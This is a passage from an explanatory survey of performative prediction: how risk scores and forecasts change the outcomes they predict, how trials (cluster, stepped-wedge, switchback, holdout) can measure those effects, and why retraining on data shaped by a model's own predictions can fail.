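The researchers tested this on 200,000 cases from American census data, with simulated effects of the predictions. In each of the three situations, the second model predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as one trained directly on the new data. When none of the situations applied, adding the old predictions to the inputs made the errors larger than leaving them out.

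The experiments show that the mathematics works with a realistic amount of data, but they don't show that a real lender or hospital meets the conditions. The theory also assumes that predictions change outcomes but not the recorded facts they are based on, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. The most practical lesson is to save every prediction with its outcome, since few public datasets include both.

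### The dispute over what to predict

If a prediction influences its own outcome, its developer has to decide whether that influence should count. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) considers scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In the paper's invented case, a judge sends an 18-year-old with no criminal record to prison because of a high score. He joins a gang there for protection and kills a man after his release. The score was right only because it helped put him in prison.

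They argue that such scores should reflect only causes that operate regardless of the prediction. Suppose judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often, and prison made them more likely to reoffend. Blue hair would then predict reoffending, and a developer working from past records would include it in the score. Membership of a violent extremist group, by contrast, predicts further violence whatever the sentence.

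One way to tell these apart is to compare people who received the same sentence, among whom blue hair should no longer predict anything. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen present this as an illustration and acknowledge that it is crude. The comparison can fail if judges also imprison people for unrecorded signs of danger. Some prisoners with blue hair would then be there only because of their hair, so blue hair would wrongly appear to make people less dangerous.

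They also ask developers to predict the outcome under each possible sentence, which would give a judge more information. Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending after probation and 50% after prison. A score that left out the effect of prison would be 30%, so the judge would not learn that prison raises the risk by 20 percentage points.

A Wisconsin court referred to Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when it refused him probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the court should instead have asked whether it would have imposed the same sentence if the score had been low.

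Some critics may worry that the standard would prevent scores from doing good, for example when a low score keeps someone out of prison. Its proponents answer that developers need to understand a score's effects, not necessarily remove them. Another objection is that nobody could afford to build a tool that met the standard. The proponents do not call for a moratorium on such tools, because judges who rely on their own impressions can also make a prediction come true, and those impressions are harder to examine.

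#### The case for predicting each action's outcome

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, make a broader argument about public agencies, blaming the ambiguity of ordinary predictions rather than their influence. "This patient is at high risk" can mean that the patient will do badly whatever the doctor does, or that the patient will do badly only if the doctor does nothing. A standard model's prediction has neither meaning, because it describes what will happen if everyone carries on as usual.

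A medical example comes from a study in Pittsburgh, where a model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. If doctors sent them home because of the prediction, more would die.

Suppose 5% of these patients die with hospital care and 20% die at home. The old records give a prediction of 5%, which becomes wrong as soon as doctors act on it. The developer could look for a consistent forecast instead. If doctors responded to a published risk of 12.5% by admitting half of the patients, 12.5% would die and the forecast would be right. But more patients would die than if doctors admitted them all.

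Publishing both numbers avoids the problem. "5% in hospital, 20% at home" stays true whatever the doctor decides, so the developer doesn't need to find a fixed point. This holds only if the prediction doesn't change how well each option works. Zezulka and Genin accept that a reassuring forecast could make hospital staff complacent, or that a patient who overheard an alarming one could respond less well to treatment, but they expect such effects to be small.

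Another approach is to publish whatever number leads to the best result. In one imagined case, developers understate the risk of unemployed women in Graz so that they get training, which caseworkers there give to people at moderate risk. The caseworkers notice, stop trusting the scores and change their own rules. The false train display would fail for the same reason.

Some systems list the people an agency should help instead of giving predictions. Zezulka and Genin object that such a list has somebody's values built into it. If one caseworker wants to help the neediest and another wants the largest effect for the money, the list can't settle their disagreement. But if they knew that a man's risk of long-term unemployment was 70% without training and 50% with it, each could judge the case by their own values and understand the other's view.

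Their earlier work with Swiss records suggests that this can settle some political disputes. People at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. In the projections, giving them priority narrowed the gap between men and women without increasing overall long-term unemployment. Supporters of efficiency and those who put the worst-off first could therefore back the same policy, although Zezulka and Genin warn that this won't always be so.

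#### Objections

The most serious objection is that the outcomes of actions not taken are so hard to estimate that agencies should use ordinary forecasts instead. Zezulka and Genin cite Grote and Buchholz for this objection, and reply that the methods are improving and that a misleading forecast can be worse than a difficult estimate. Their reply is good when past decisions varied and the reasons for them were recorded. It is much weaker when an agency has never offered a course to some group, because its records then contain no data for estimating the course's effect on that group.

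Interference is also a problem for this proposal. If an agency trains 1,000 people as welders in a town with 200 vacancies, each person's chance of finding work depends on how many others took the course. An estimate based on a year when it trained 50 people would be too optimistic.

An agency that makes a separate prediction for each action still makes value judgements when it chooses which outcome to predict and which actions to include. If it models job training but not childcare, a parent who can't work without childcare may seem impossible to help.

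Even so, the proposal is the best of these options when someone uses predictions to allocate help, because it addresses the question that person faces. When the estimates are poor, the agency can say so, whereas a single score that looks accurate hides the problem. For a public crowding display, where nobody allocates anything, a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it remains the better target.

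### What researchers have to report

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives medical researchers a checklist of 27 main items for papers about prediction models. Under the items relevant here, researchers should state the model's purpose, its intended users and its place in patients' care. They should also report which treatments patients received and, where applicable, how the analysis handled them.

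These requirements address a gap in reporting. Pajouheshnia and colleagues cite a review of heart-disease models in which very few validation studies reported any information about treatment during follow-up. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a sepsis study could comply by stating that three-quarters of the flagged patients received early treatment and that the analysis did not account for this.

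Balcarcel and colleagues note that the checklist does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its accuracy after deployment. *The risks of risk assessment* calls for guidelines requiring authors to state in advance which treatment decision a model supports and then predict a risk that matches that decision. For the sepsis model, that would mean replacing "risk of septic shock" with "risk of septic shock if staff do not start early treatment", and testing the prediction against an estimate of that risk.

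## Experiments that measure what a prediction does

The most reliable way to measure a prediction's effect is to release it for some people, chosen at random, and withhold it for the rest. The model still makes a prediction for everyone, and the researchers store the ones they withhold. They can then take patients with a 40% risk score, for example, and compare those whose doctors saw the score with those whose doctors didn't. Unlike an estimate from hospital records, this comparison doesn't require data on every reason for treatment, because the researchers assign patients to the two groups at random.

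Researchers also have to decide whether to randomise people, wards, cities or days. A poor choice can hide a real effect completely.

### When the comparison group also benefits

Suppose 1,000 drivers take the same jammed road every morning, and the trip takes 30 minutes. A navigation app picks half of them at random and sends them along another route, which takes 25 minutes. With 500 fewer cars on the original road, the trip there also takes 25 minutes.

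| | Diverted drivers | Drivers who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| During the experiment | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

A researcher who compared the two groups during the experiment would find no difference and conclude that the app's advice was useless, although everyone saved five minutes. Because of this interference, the researcher can't use the drivers who stayed to measure how long the trip takes without the app's advice. That requires a day or a city in which the app diverts nobody.

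Interference can also make a useless policy look effective. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 vacancies, and an employment office sends a random half of the job seekers on a course. If 60 of the trained people and 40 of the others find work, the course seems to raise the chance of a job from 40% to 60%, even though 100 people would have found work without it.

### Randomising individuals

Randomising individuals works well when a prediction affects only the person it is about. A university could test emailed dropout warnings this way, because one student's email has little effect on another student's exams. The design also gives precise estimates, because each person counts as a separate observation.

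Comparing a group with predictions to a group without them works less well when the same professional deals with both. A nurse who sees alerts for half of her patients may learn which signs set them off and watch for those signs in the other half. Suppose alerts cut the risk of shock from 40% to 20%, but what the nurse learns also cuts it to 30% in patients without alerts. The trial would then measure a drop of 10 percentage points, which is only half of the benefit.

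### Randomising wards, hospitals or schools

A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole wards, hospitals or schools, so that each staff member works under one policy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this design for prognostic models in intensive care. It assumes that the policy in one cluster has little effect on the others. Nurses who move between wards can take habits with them, so randomising hospitals reduces this risk, but a trial can usually recruit fewer hospitals than wards.

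The number of clusters matters because patients in the same hospital share its staff, routines and outbreaks. Statisticians measure their similarity with the intracluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if patients in a hospital are no more alike than patients in different hospitals. When a trial compares hospitals with each other, $m$ patients from one hospital provide as much information as this number of unrelated patients:

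$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, 350 patients from one hospital provide as much information as 78 unrelated patients. Recruiting 3,500 from that hospital would raise this only to 97. Adding patients therefore can't make up for having only two hospitals in each group.

### Introducing a prediction in steps

In a stepped-wedge trial, such as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, clusters start using the prediction in random order until all of them have it. The design suits a service that managers plan to install in every hospital but can't install everywhere at once. The numbers below show how many periods each hospital has had an alert, following a diagram in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions*.

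| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hospital D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, note that most earlier studies of such scores were before-and-after comparisons, which other events can distort. In periods 2 to 4 of a stepped-wedge trial, some hospitals have the alert and others don't, which helps separate its effect from changes over time. But more hospitals have the alert as the trial goes on, so the result still depends on a statistical adjustment for time, as it did in SCREEN.

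#### Effects that build up slowly

Staff may need months to learn which alerts to trust, but the usual analysis assumes that an alert has its full effect as soon as a hospital switches it on. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that in that case the usual estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of experience, and that some of the weights can be negative.

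The table applies their formula to the schedule above, assuming that half of the variation in hospitals' average results comes from lasting differences between hospitals. In this invented case, the alert prevents no deaths at first but becomes useful later.

| Periods with the alert | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
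| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.15 | −1.2 |
| Overall | 3 on average | 1.00 | −1.4 |

The alert prevents an average of three deaths per 1,000 patients, but the analysis would on average estimate that it causes 1.4. This happens because the analysis estimates the trend in death rates partly from hospitals that already have the alert. When those hospitals improve because of the alert, the analysis counts part of the improvement as a general trend and subtracts it.

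Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect for each length of experience and then average them, but this makes the estimate less precise. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PONDER, a trial of two interventions delivered through electronic health records, using the usual method and two more flexible ones. They found no effect with any of the three, but the precision of the estimates differed.

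The more flexible analysis can also go wrong. An alert's effect may depend on the date rather than experience, for example if the alert helps more during a winter outbreak. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that an analysis based on experience can then estimate an effect with the wrong sign, while the usual analysis remains fairly accurate. Researchers therefore need to decide before the trial which kind of change is more likely.

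#### A trial with four hospitals

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a South Korean trial that follows this schedule of four hospitals and five periods. Its software, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs to predict whether a patient will have a cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers expect the main results in 2027.

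Before each hospital switched, the software calculated scores that clinicians could not see, so the researchers can compare patients who crossed the alert threshold before the switch with those who crossed it afterwards. They leave out a week around each switch so that few of the patients they compare received both kinds of care.

A serious weakness of the trial is that it has only four hospitals, which can switch in only 24 orders. Even if the order used gave the most favourable result of the 24, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The trial therefore relies heavily on its statistical model, although Kim and colleagues plan to correct for having so few hospitals.

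The main analysis also assumes an immediate effect. Leaving out one week does not allow for months of learning, though the researchers plan to check whether staff respond to alerts faster as they gain experience. They designed the trial to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among high-risk patients, from 6.7% to 4.0%, so it could easily miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

### Switching the whole system on and off

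A switchback experiment alternates a whole system between two policies, as Google did with its routing in ten cities. This suits transport because drivers across a city affect one another and the outcome appears within hours. Each city is also compared with itself. Because a week has an odd number of days, switching policies every day puts each day of the week under each policy once every two weeks.

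The main danger is carry-over, in which one period's policy affects the next period's outcome. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to the statistician William Cochran in 1939. Suppose a train's fullest carriage normally carries 200 passengers. A crowding display leads ten of them to switch carriages on the day it is on, and another ten to switch the next day because they remember what they saw. If the display were always on, the carriage would carry 180.

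| Schedule | Load with display on | Load with display off | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate every day | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every day | 185 | 195 | 10 |
| Alternate every week and ignore the first day | 180 | 200 | 20 |

Only the weekly schedule gives the true effect of 20 passengers. But six months contain only 26 weeks, compared with about 180 days, so an unusual week affects the result more than an unusual day would. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that an experiment can produce many observations from few independent assignments. A metro operator could weigh every carriage of every train for six months and still have only 26 weeks to compare.

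Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how carry-over that fades quickly affects a switchback experiment's error. Without carry-over, the error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment four times as long. Carry-over slows the rate to $T^{-1/3}$ for a standard switchback, which then has to run eight times as long to halve the error. Ignoring data from just after each switch nearly restores the $T^{-1/2}$ rate.

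This requires some idea of how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this through a series of smaller switchback experiments. In Google's experiment, a driver who discovered a good route on a day with modified routing could have taken it again the next day without being told, which would make the measured benefit too small.

Switchbacks can't measure reactions that take months to settle. Commuters may change their working hours if a display has been reliable for a year, but not if it is switched off every other week. To measure such changes, an operator could install displays on randomly chosen lines and leave them on for a year or more. Switchbacks are also a poor choice for most hospital alerts, because what nurses learn from the alerts still affects their work when the alerts are off.

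### Holdout groups

A deployed prediction keeps changing its own outcome after a trial ends. An organisation can keep measuring what happens without the prediction by using a holdout group, a random set of people whose predictions it withholds. It can't simply use people who were scored but not treated, because staff usually had a reason for not treating them.

Before launch, the organisation can run the model for everybody without acting on its predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a test of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at risk, while officials continued to allocate help without it. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. This figure shows outcomes without the model, but not without any help, because twelve people had received rental assistance under the existing system.

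After launch, withholding scores has a cost. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, ask how large a holdout should be if its data will train the next version of the model. For $N$ people, of whom $n$ are in the holdout, the total cost is:

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost (for example, the number of illnesses) for a person without a score, and $k_2(n)$ is the average cost for a person scored by a model trained on $n$ people. A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but makes the next model better for everyone else.

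Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 patients, and 5% of those without a score have a stroke. With a score, the rate is 3% plus $2/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training data.

| People in the holdout | Strokes in the holdout | Strokes among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 392 | 402 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 288 | 338 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 152 | 402 |

The best holdout size is 1,000 people. At that size, withholding the score from one more person raises the expected number of strokes by as much as the slightly better model lowers it for everyone else. A holdout 900 people too small leads to 500 strokes, whereas one 900 too large leads to about 347, so a hospital that is unsure should choose the larger size.

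The formula assumes that $k_1$ doesn't depend on the size of the holdout. This assumption fails if doctors learn from the scores and apply what they learn to patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving some doctors only holdout patients, which turns the holdout into a cluster design.

Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, illustrates the method. Doctors can use a risk score to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, with about 8,170 expected cases overall. The calculation used published results and synthetic data because the original records were not available, so the number is only an example.

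#### Whether withholding a score is fair

People in the holdout lose the benefit of the score. The paper gives two slightly different estimates of the risk without a score, which imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,300 women. These women would gain little in return, because the improved model helps later patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that avoiding a holdout can harm more people. If risks change and the hospital has no data unaffected by its predictions, every patient may get an inaccurate score. A holdout limits the harm to a small group. They accept that some services can't leave even one person without a score and must therefore use a less accurate model. A holdout is easier to defend for tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works well.

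The reply is convincing when the hospital needs new data and can't get them another way, but weaker when treatment records are good enough to estimate the risk without treatment. The objection also depends on the score being helpful, which many hospitals have never tested. If nobody knows whether the score helps, a random holdout is as fair as any other trial.

A holdout that is the best size for retraining the score may still be too small to test it. In the pre-eclampsia example, the holdout would have about 230 cases, and that number would typically vary by about 15 by chance. A true difference of 15 to 35 cases could therefore go unnoticed.

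### What to measure

A trial has to record what people did as well as the forecast error. VITAL-MD records whether alerts led to tests, fluids, consultations or a move to intensive care. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier trial, CoMET, in which a screen showing patients' risk did not improve their outcomes. When a trial finds no benefit, behavioural data can show whether staff ignored the prediction or acted on it without helping patients.

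An experiment's main outcome should be one that responses to the prediction can't change merely by altering which events get counted. VITAL-MD counts cardiac arrests that require resuscitation, but one of its listed responses to an alert is to recommend an order not to resuscitate. If alerts led to more of these orders, recorded arrests could fall while just as many patients died. The trial also records deaths and these orders, so the researchers can check for this.

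*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a trial of a warning score based on patterns in nurses' records. The trial's outcomes are deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days. Some of these are hard to interpret on their own. For example, a good alert could increase transfers by prompting staff to move patients earlier, so a rise in transfers would be worrying only if deaths did not fall.

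The data also need to include people who never saw the prediction. VITAL-MD will compare patients without alerts before and after each switch, which could show whether alerts took attention away from them. Arora and Kreidieh included the roads that received diverted traffic. An employment office would need to follow job seekers outside its programme.

### Whether trials are too slow

Balcarcel and colleagues accept that randomised trials are the best test, but note that these trials can take several years. By then, patients and medical practice may have changed, and the model may need retraining and retesting. Delay is a small problem for a navigation app, whose owner can test a new version with a switchback in weeks or months, but a much larger one for a dropout model whose outcomes take four or five years to appear.

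*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses part of an older model's trial to test a new model. The earlier trial already contains evidence about treating patients whom both models flag as high-risk, so researchers recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags.

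In a simulated trial of extra MRI scans for women at high risk of breast cancer, the old model had already flagged 46.6% of the women flagged by the new one. Reusing those women's data cut the number of new participants needed from 20,392 to about 10,900. The size of the reduction depends on how much the models overlap in whom they flag. Two sepsis models agreed on 64.8% of high-risk cases, but a model built to predict breast density flagged only 2.5% of the women flagged by the cancer model.

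BRIDGE assumes that similar patients would have the same outcomes in both trials. If more high-risk women now take a preventive drug, for example, the old data overstate their risk. The simulated trial also randomised the scan among women the model had flagged, so it could show whether the scan helps them, but not whether doctors would order it after seeing a score.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, use an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst results a new model could have, allowing for doctors trusting a more accurate model more. Suppose the old model sent alerts for patients with a risk above 40%, and the new one sends them for patients above 30%. The trial contains no evidence about alerts for patients between 30% and 40%. If they make up 10% of all patients, the best and worst possible survival rates are at least 10 percentage points apart. SCREEN's estimated benefit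 was only about half a point, so limits this wide would rarely be enough to decide whether to adopt an update.

Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in the first trial. They also warn against choosing an updated model by its accuracy. In their simulation, a model that was 62.5% accurate led to 48% survival, while one that was 47.5% accurate led to 71% survival. The more accurate model alerted doctors to obvious cases, which they were probably watching already, while the less accurate one alerted them to patients whom an alert could help.

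*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the limits by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. The method also requires that predictions do not change the facts they are about. This is reasonable for a model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, because its output doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. The method doesn't cover self-defeating forecasts, such as an alert for septic shock, which can prompt treatment that prevents the shock.

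For such forecasts, a hospital could test the alert service as a whole instead of each version of the model. It would randomly assign wards to use the alert, with all its updates, or to go without it. The trial would show whether patients were better off with the service, though not which update helped, and the hospital would not have to start again whenever the model changed.

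## Retraining a model on data it has changed

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, its developers usually retrain it on recent data. This is sensible when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the model's own predictions changed the outcomes, the recent data reflect people's reactions to the old model, and people will react differently to the new one. Repeated retraining may lead to a model that stops changing, but it can also make predictions swing back and forth or cause people who need help to lose it.

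### Full and partial updates

The simplest way for the two-train operator to retrain is to publish each day's count as the next day's forecast. Under the original rule, the error halves each time, so seven retrainings bring the forecast from an initial 700 to within one passenger of the consistent forecast, 633.

If passengers react three times as strongly, the errors grow, and on the fourth day the rule gives a load of 1,188. There are only 1,000 passengers, so all of them board train A. The operator then forecasts 1,000, and everybody takes train B. The next forecast is 0, so everybody returns to train A, and the cycle repeats for as long as the operator keeps retraining.

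The operator can avoid this by moving the forecast only part of the way towards the latest count. The table compares full updates with updates that go halfway.

| Day | Forecast, full updates | Passengers on train A | Forecast, half updates | Passengers on train A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 850 | 550 | 625 |
| 3 | 850 | 175 | 588 | 569 |
| 4 | 175 | 1,000 | 578 | 583 |
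| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 580 | 579 |

If the operator moves a fraction $w$ of the way, each error is $1 - 2.5w$ times the previous one. The forecasts converge for any $w$ below 0.8, and with $w = 0.4$ they reach 580 in one step. Very small steps converge slowly. With $w = 0.05$, the operator removes only an eighth of the error each day.

Partial updates work here because passengers move against the forecast. In the earlier bank example, each extra forecast withdrawal leads to 1.5 more actual ones, so a forecast of 600 produces 650 withdrawals. Moving the forecast halfway to 650 gives 625, which is further than 600 from the consistent forecast of 500. Smaller steps would delay the bank run but not prevent it.

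### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which full retraining converges for models with many parameters. It depends on three quantities:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. There is then a single best model for any fixed data, and the loss rises quickly on either side of it.
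- The loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient, which is its slope as the parameters change, shifts by at most $\beta$ when a data point moves by one unit. The original theorem sets the same limit for changes in the parameters.
- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

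If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\phi$. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces from the data that $\theta$ causes.

1. $G(\phi)$ is the best model for the data from $\phi$, so the average gradient at that point is zero.
2. Now replace the data from $\phi$ with the data from $\theta$. The data move by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$, so the gradient at $G(\phi)$ changes from zero to at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$.
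3. The best model for the new data is $G(\theta)$. By strong convexity, the gradient at $G(\phi)$ is at least $\gamma$ times the distance between $G(\phi)$ and $G(\theta)$.

Putting the last two steps together gives:

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\phi\|$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining any two different models brings them closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one model then stays the same after retraining, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting model.

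For the trains, using half the squared error as the loss gives $\gamma = \beta = 1$. Raising the forecast by one passenger changes the load by half a passenger, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the error halves each day. With the stronger reaction, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and the condition fails. If the ratio is just under 1, the forecast converges slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, the operator would need 40 retrainings to get within one passenger, compared with seven at 0.5.

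The theorem depends on the size of the reaction but not its direction, so it doesn't distinguish the trains from the bank run and can't show that partial updates will fix one but not the other. Perdomo and colleagues have a separate theorem for small gradient steps, which amount to partial updates in the train example, but it also requires a weak reaction and doesn't cover the case of 1.5.

They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. For instance, if the loss is a straight line, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and even a tiny reaction can move it from one end to the other at every retraining.

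#### When the reaction is too strong

A developer could try to meet the condition by adding curvature to the loss, for example with a penalty for distance from a default value. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can remove the solutions worth finding. Suppose the operator facing the stronger reaction always publishes the average of the latest count and 500. The forecasts now converge to 557, but 614 people board.

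Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in a game between several players. No efficient method is known for that problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even for squared error and straight-line reactions. It concerns models with many parameters, so the train operator can still solve one equation to get 580.

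Cut-offs cause a different problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the assumption that predictions have a weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act when a score crosses a threshold. One of its examples is Wisconsin's dropout warnings, although the estimated jump at that cut-off could have been due to chance.

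The effect of a cut-off also depends on how people's scores are spread. If 200 patients share the same score, a slight change in the model can move all of them across the cut-off. If their scores vary, the same change moves only a few, and the data for the whole population change gradually, though they may still change too quickly for the theorem to apply.

#### When other things change too

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for outside changes by treating the data as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ does not respond to the model and the rest does. This multiplies the ratio in the theorem by $1-\alpha$. If half of the strongly reacting passengers never looked at the display, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and full retraining would converge.

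Outside changes also move the stable model. Suppose that, under the original rule, train A becomes more popular and would gain 30 passengers a day if the forecast stayed the same. Some passengers avoid the train as its forecast rises, so the load grows by only 20 a day. If the operator publishes yesterday's count as today's forecast, the forecast is 20 too low every day. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that the extra error from retraining depends on how far the stable model moves over time. Retraining therefore works well when outside changes are slow, but badly when they are sudden.

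### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that *that* model's deployment would produce. In symbols, where "arg min" means the parameters that give the lowest value:

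$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)] \qquad\quad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The definition of stability holds the data fixed while comparing models, whereas the definition of optimality lets the data change with each model.

In the original train example, 633 is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. Now suppose that the load also varies randomly from day to day, and that higher forecasts make it less predictable, with a variance of $45f$. The performative risk is the squared gap between the forecast and the average load, plus the variance:

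$$PR(f) = (950 - 1.5f)^2 + 45f$$

This is lowest when $950 - 1.5f = 15$, which gives a forecast of about 623.

| Forecast | Average load | Squared gap | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 633 (stable) | 633 | 0 | 28,500 | 28,500 |
| 623 (optimal) | 638 | 225 | 28,050 | 28,275 |

Retraining still settles on a forecast of 633. Once a day's counts have been collected, choosing a different forecast can't change how much they varied, so the best fit is their average. The optimal forecast is 15 passengers too low on average, but it makes the load slightly more predictable.

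The difference here is under 1%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together whenever the loss is strongly convex, the reaction is weak, and the loss doesn't change too fast as the data move.

#### Why neither need be good for people

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with a biased coin, and their formula also applies to loans. Suppose that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of an equally large group would default if no risk scores were published. Suppose also that each percentage point by which a published risk differs from 50% moves the true risk by 0.2 points in the same direction.

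| Model | Published risks | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

Both models leave the high-risk group worse off than it would be without scores. The optimal model harms the group more because it exaggerates the risks, which makes defaults easier to predict. A lender that cared about defaults in the high-risk group would have to include them in the loss function, since a loss based only on accuracy does not penalise them.

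Stability is not a safer goal. The retrained ECMO model described earlier is stable because the hospital withholds treatment from patients the model predicts will die, and they die. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it. They add that developers can check for stability by collecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the new model fits better. No such check exists for optimality, because data from one model don't show what would happen under another.

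### When retraining switches off a useful alert

In the earlier sepsis example, a model predicted a 40% risk of septic shock for 200 patients, and alerts lowered the rate to 25%. Suppose the software sends an alert whenever the predicted risk is at least 30%, and the hospital retrains the model on each period's records.

| Period | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who go into shock |
|---|---|---|---|
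| Before the model | None | No | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| First version | 40% | Yes | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Second version | 25% | No | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Third version | 40% | Yes | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The second version accurately describes the records it was trained on, but using it leads to 30 more cases of shock than using the first. Every version fits the previous period but is wrong by 15 percentage points in the period when it is used. To someone who doesn't know about the alerts, the disease would seem to alternate between more and less dangerous.

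Using all past records instead of only the latest ones makes the swings less frequent but doesn't end them. The average predicted risk hovers around 30%, and the alerts are on for two periods out of three. In the long run, about 30% of patients go into shock, compared with 25% if the alerts had stayed on.

This result is stable in the technical sense that no single model would have a lower average error on the resulting data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study learning methods whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among the stored versions of such a model, as in Perdomo's method described earlier, gives a stable mixture however people respond. In the hospital, this random choice would still leave about a third of the patients without a useful alert.

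#### Updating after interventions

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this practice "naive updating". Its example is a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug raises a patient's risk, so doctors stop prescribing it to high-risk patients. When developers retrain the score, they pair the old prescription records with outcomes from after patients stopped taking the drug. The new score therefore underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who trust it may prescribe the drug again.

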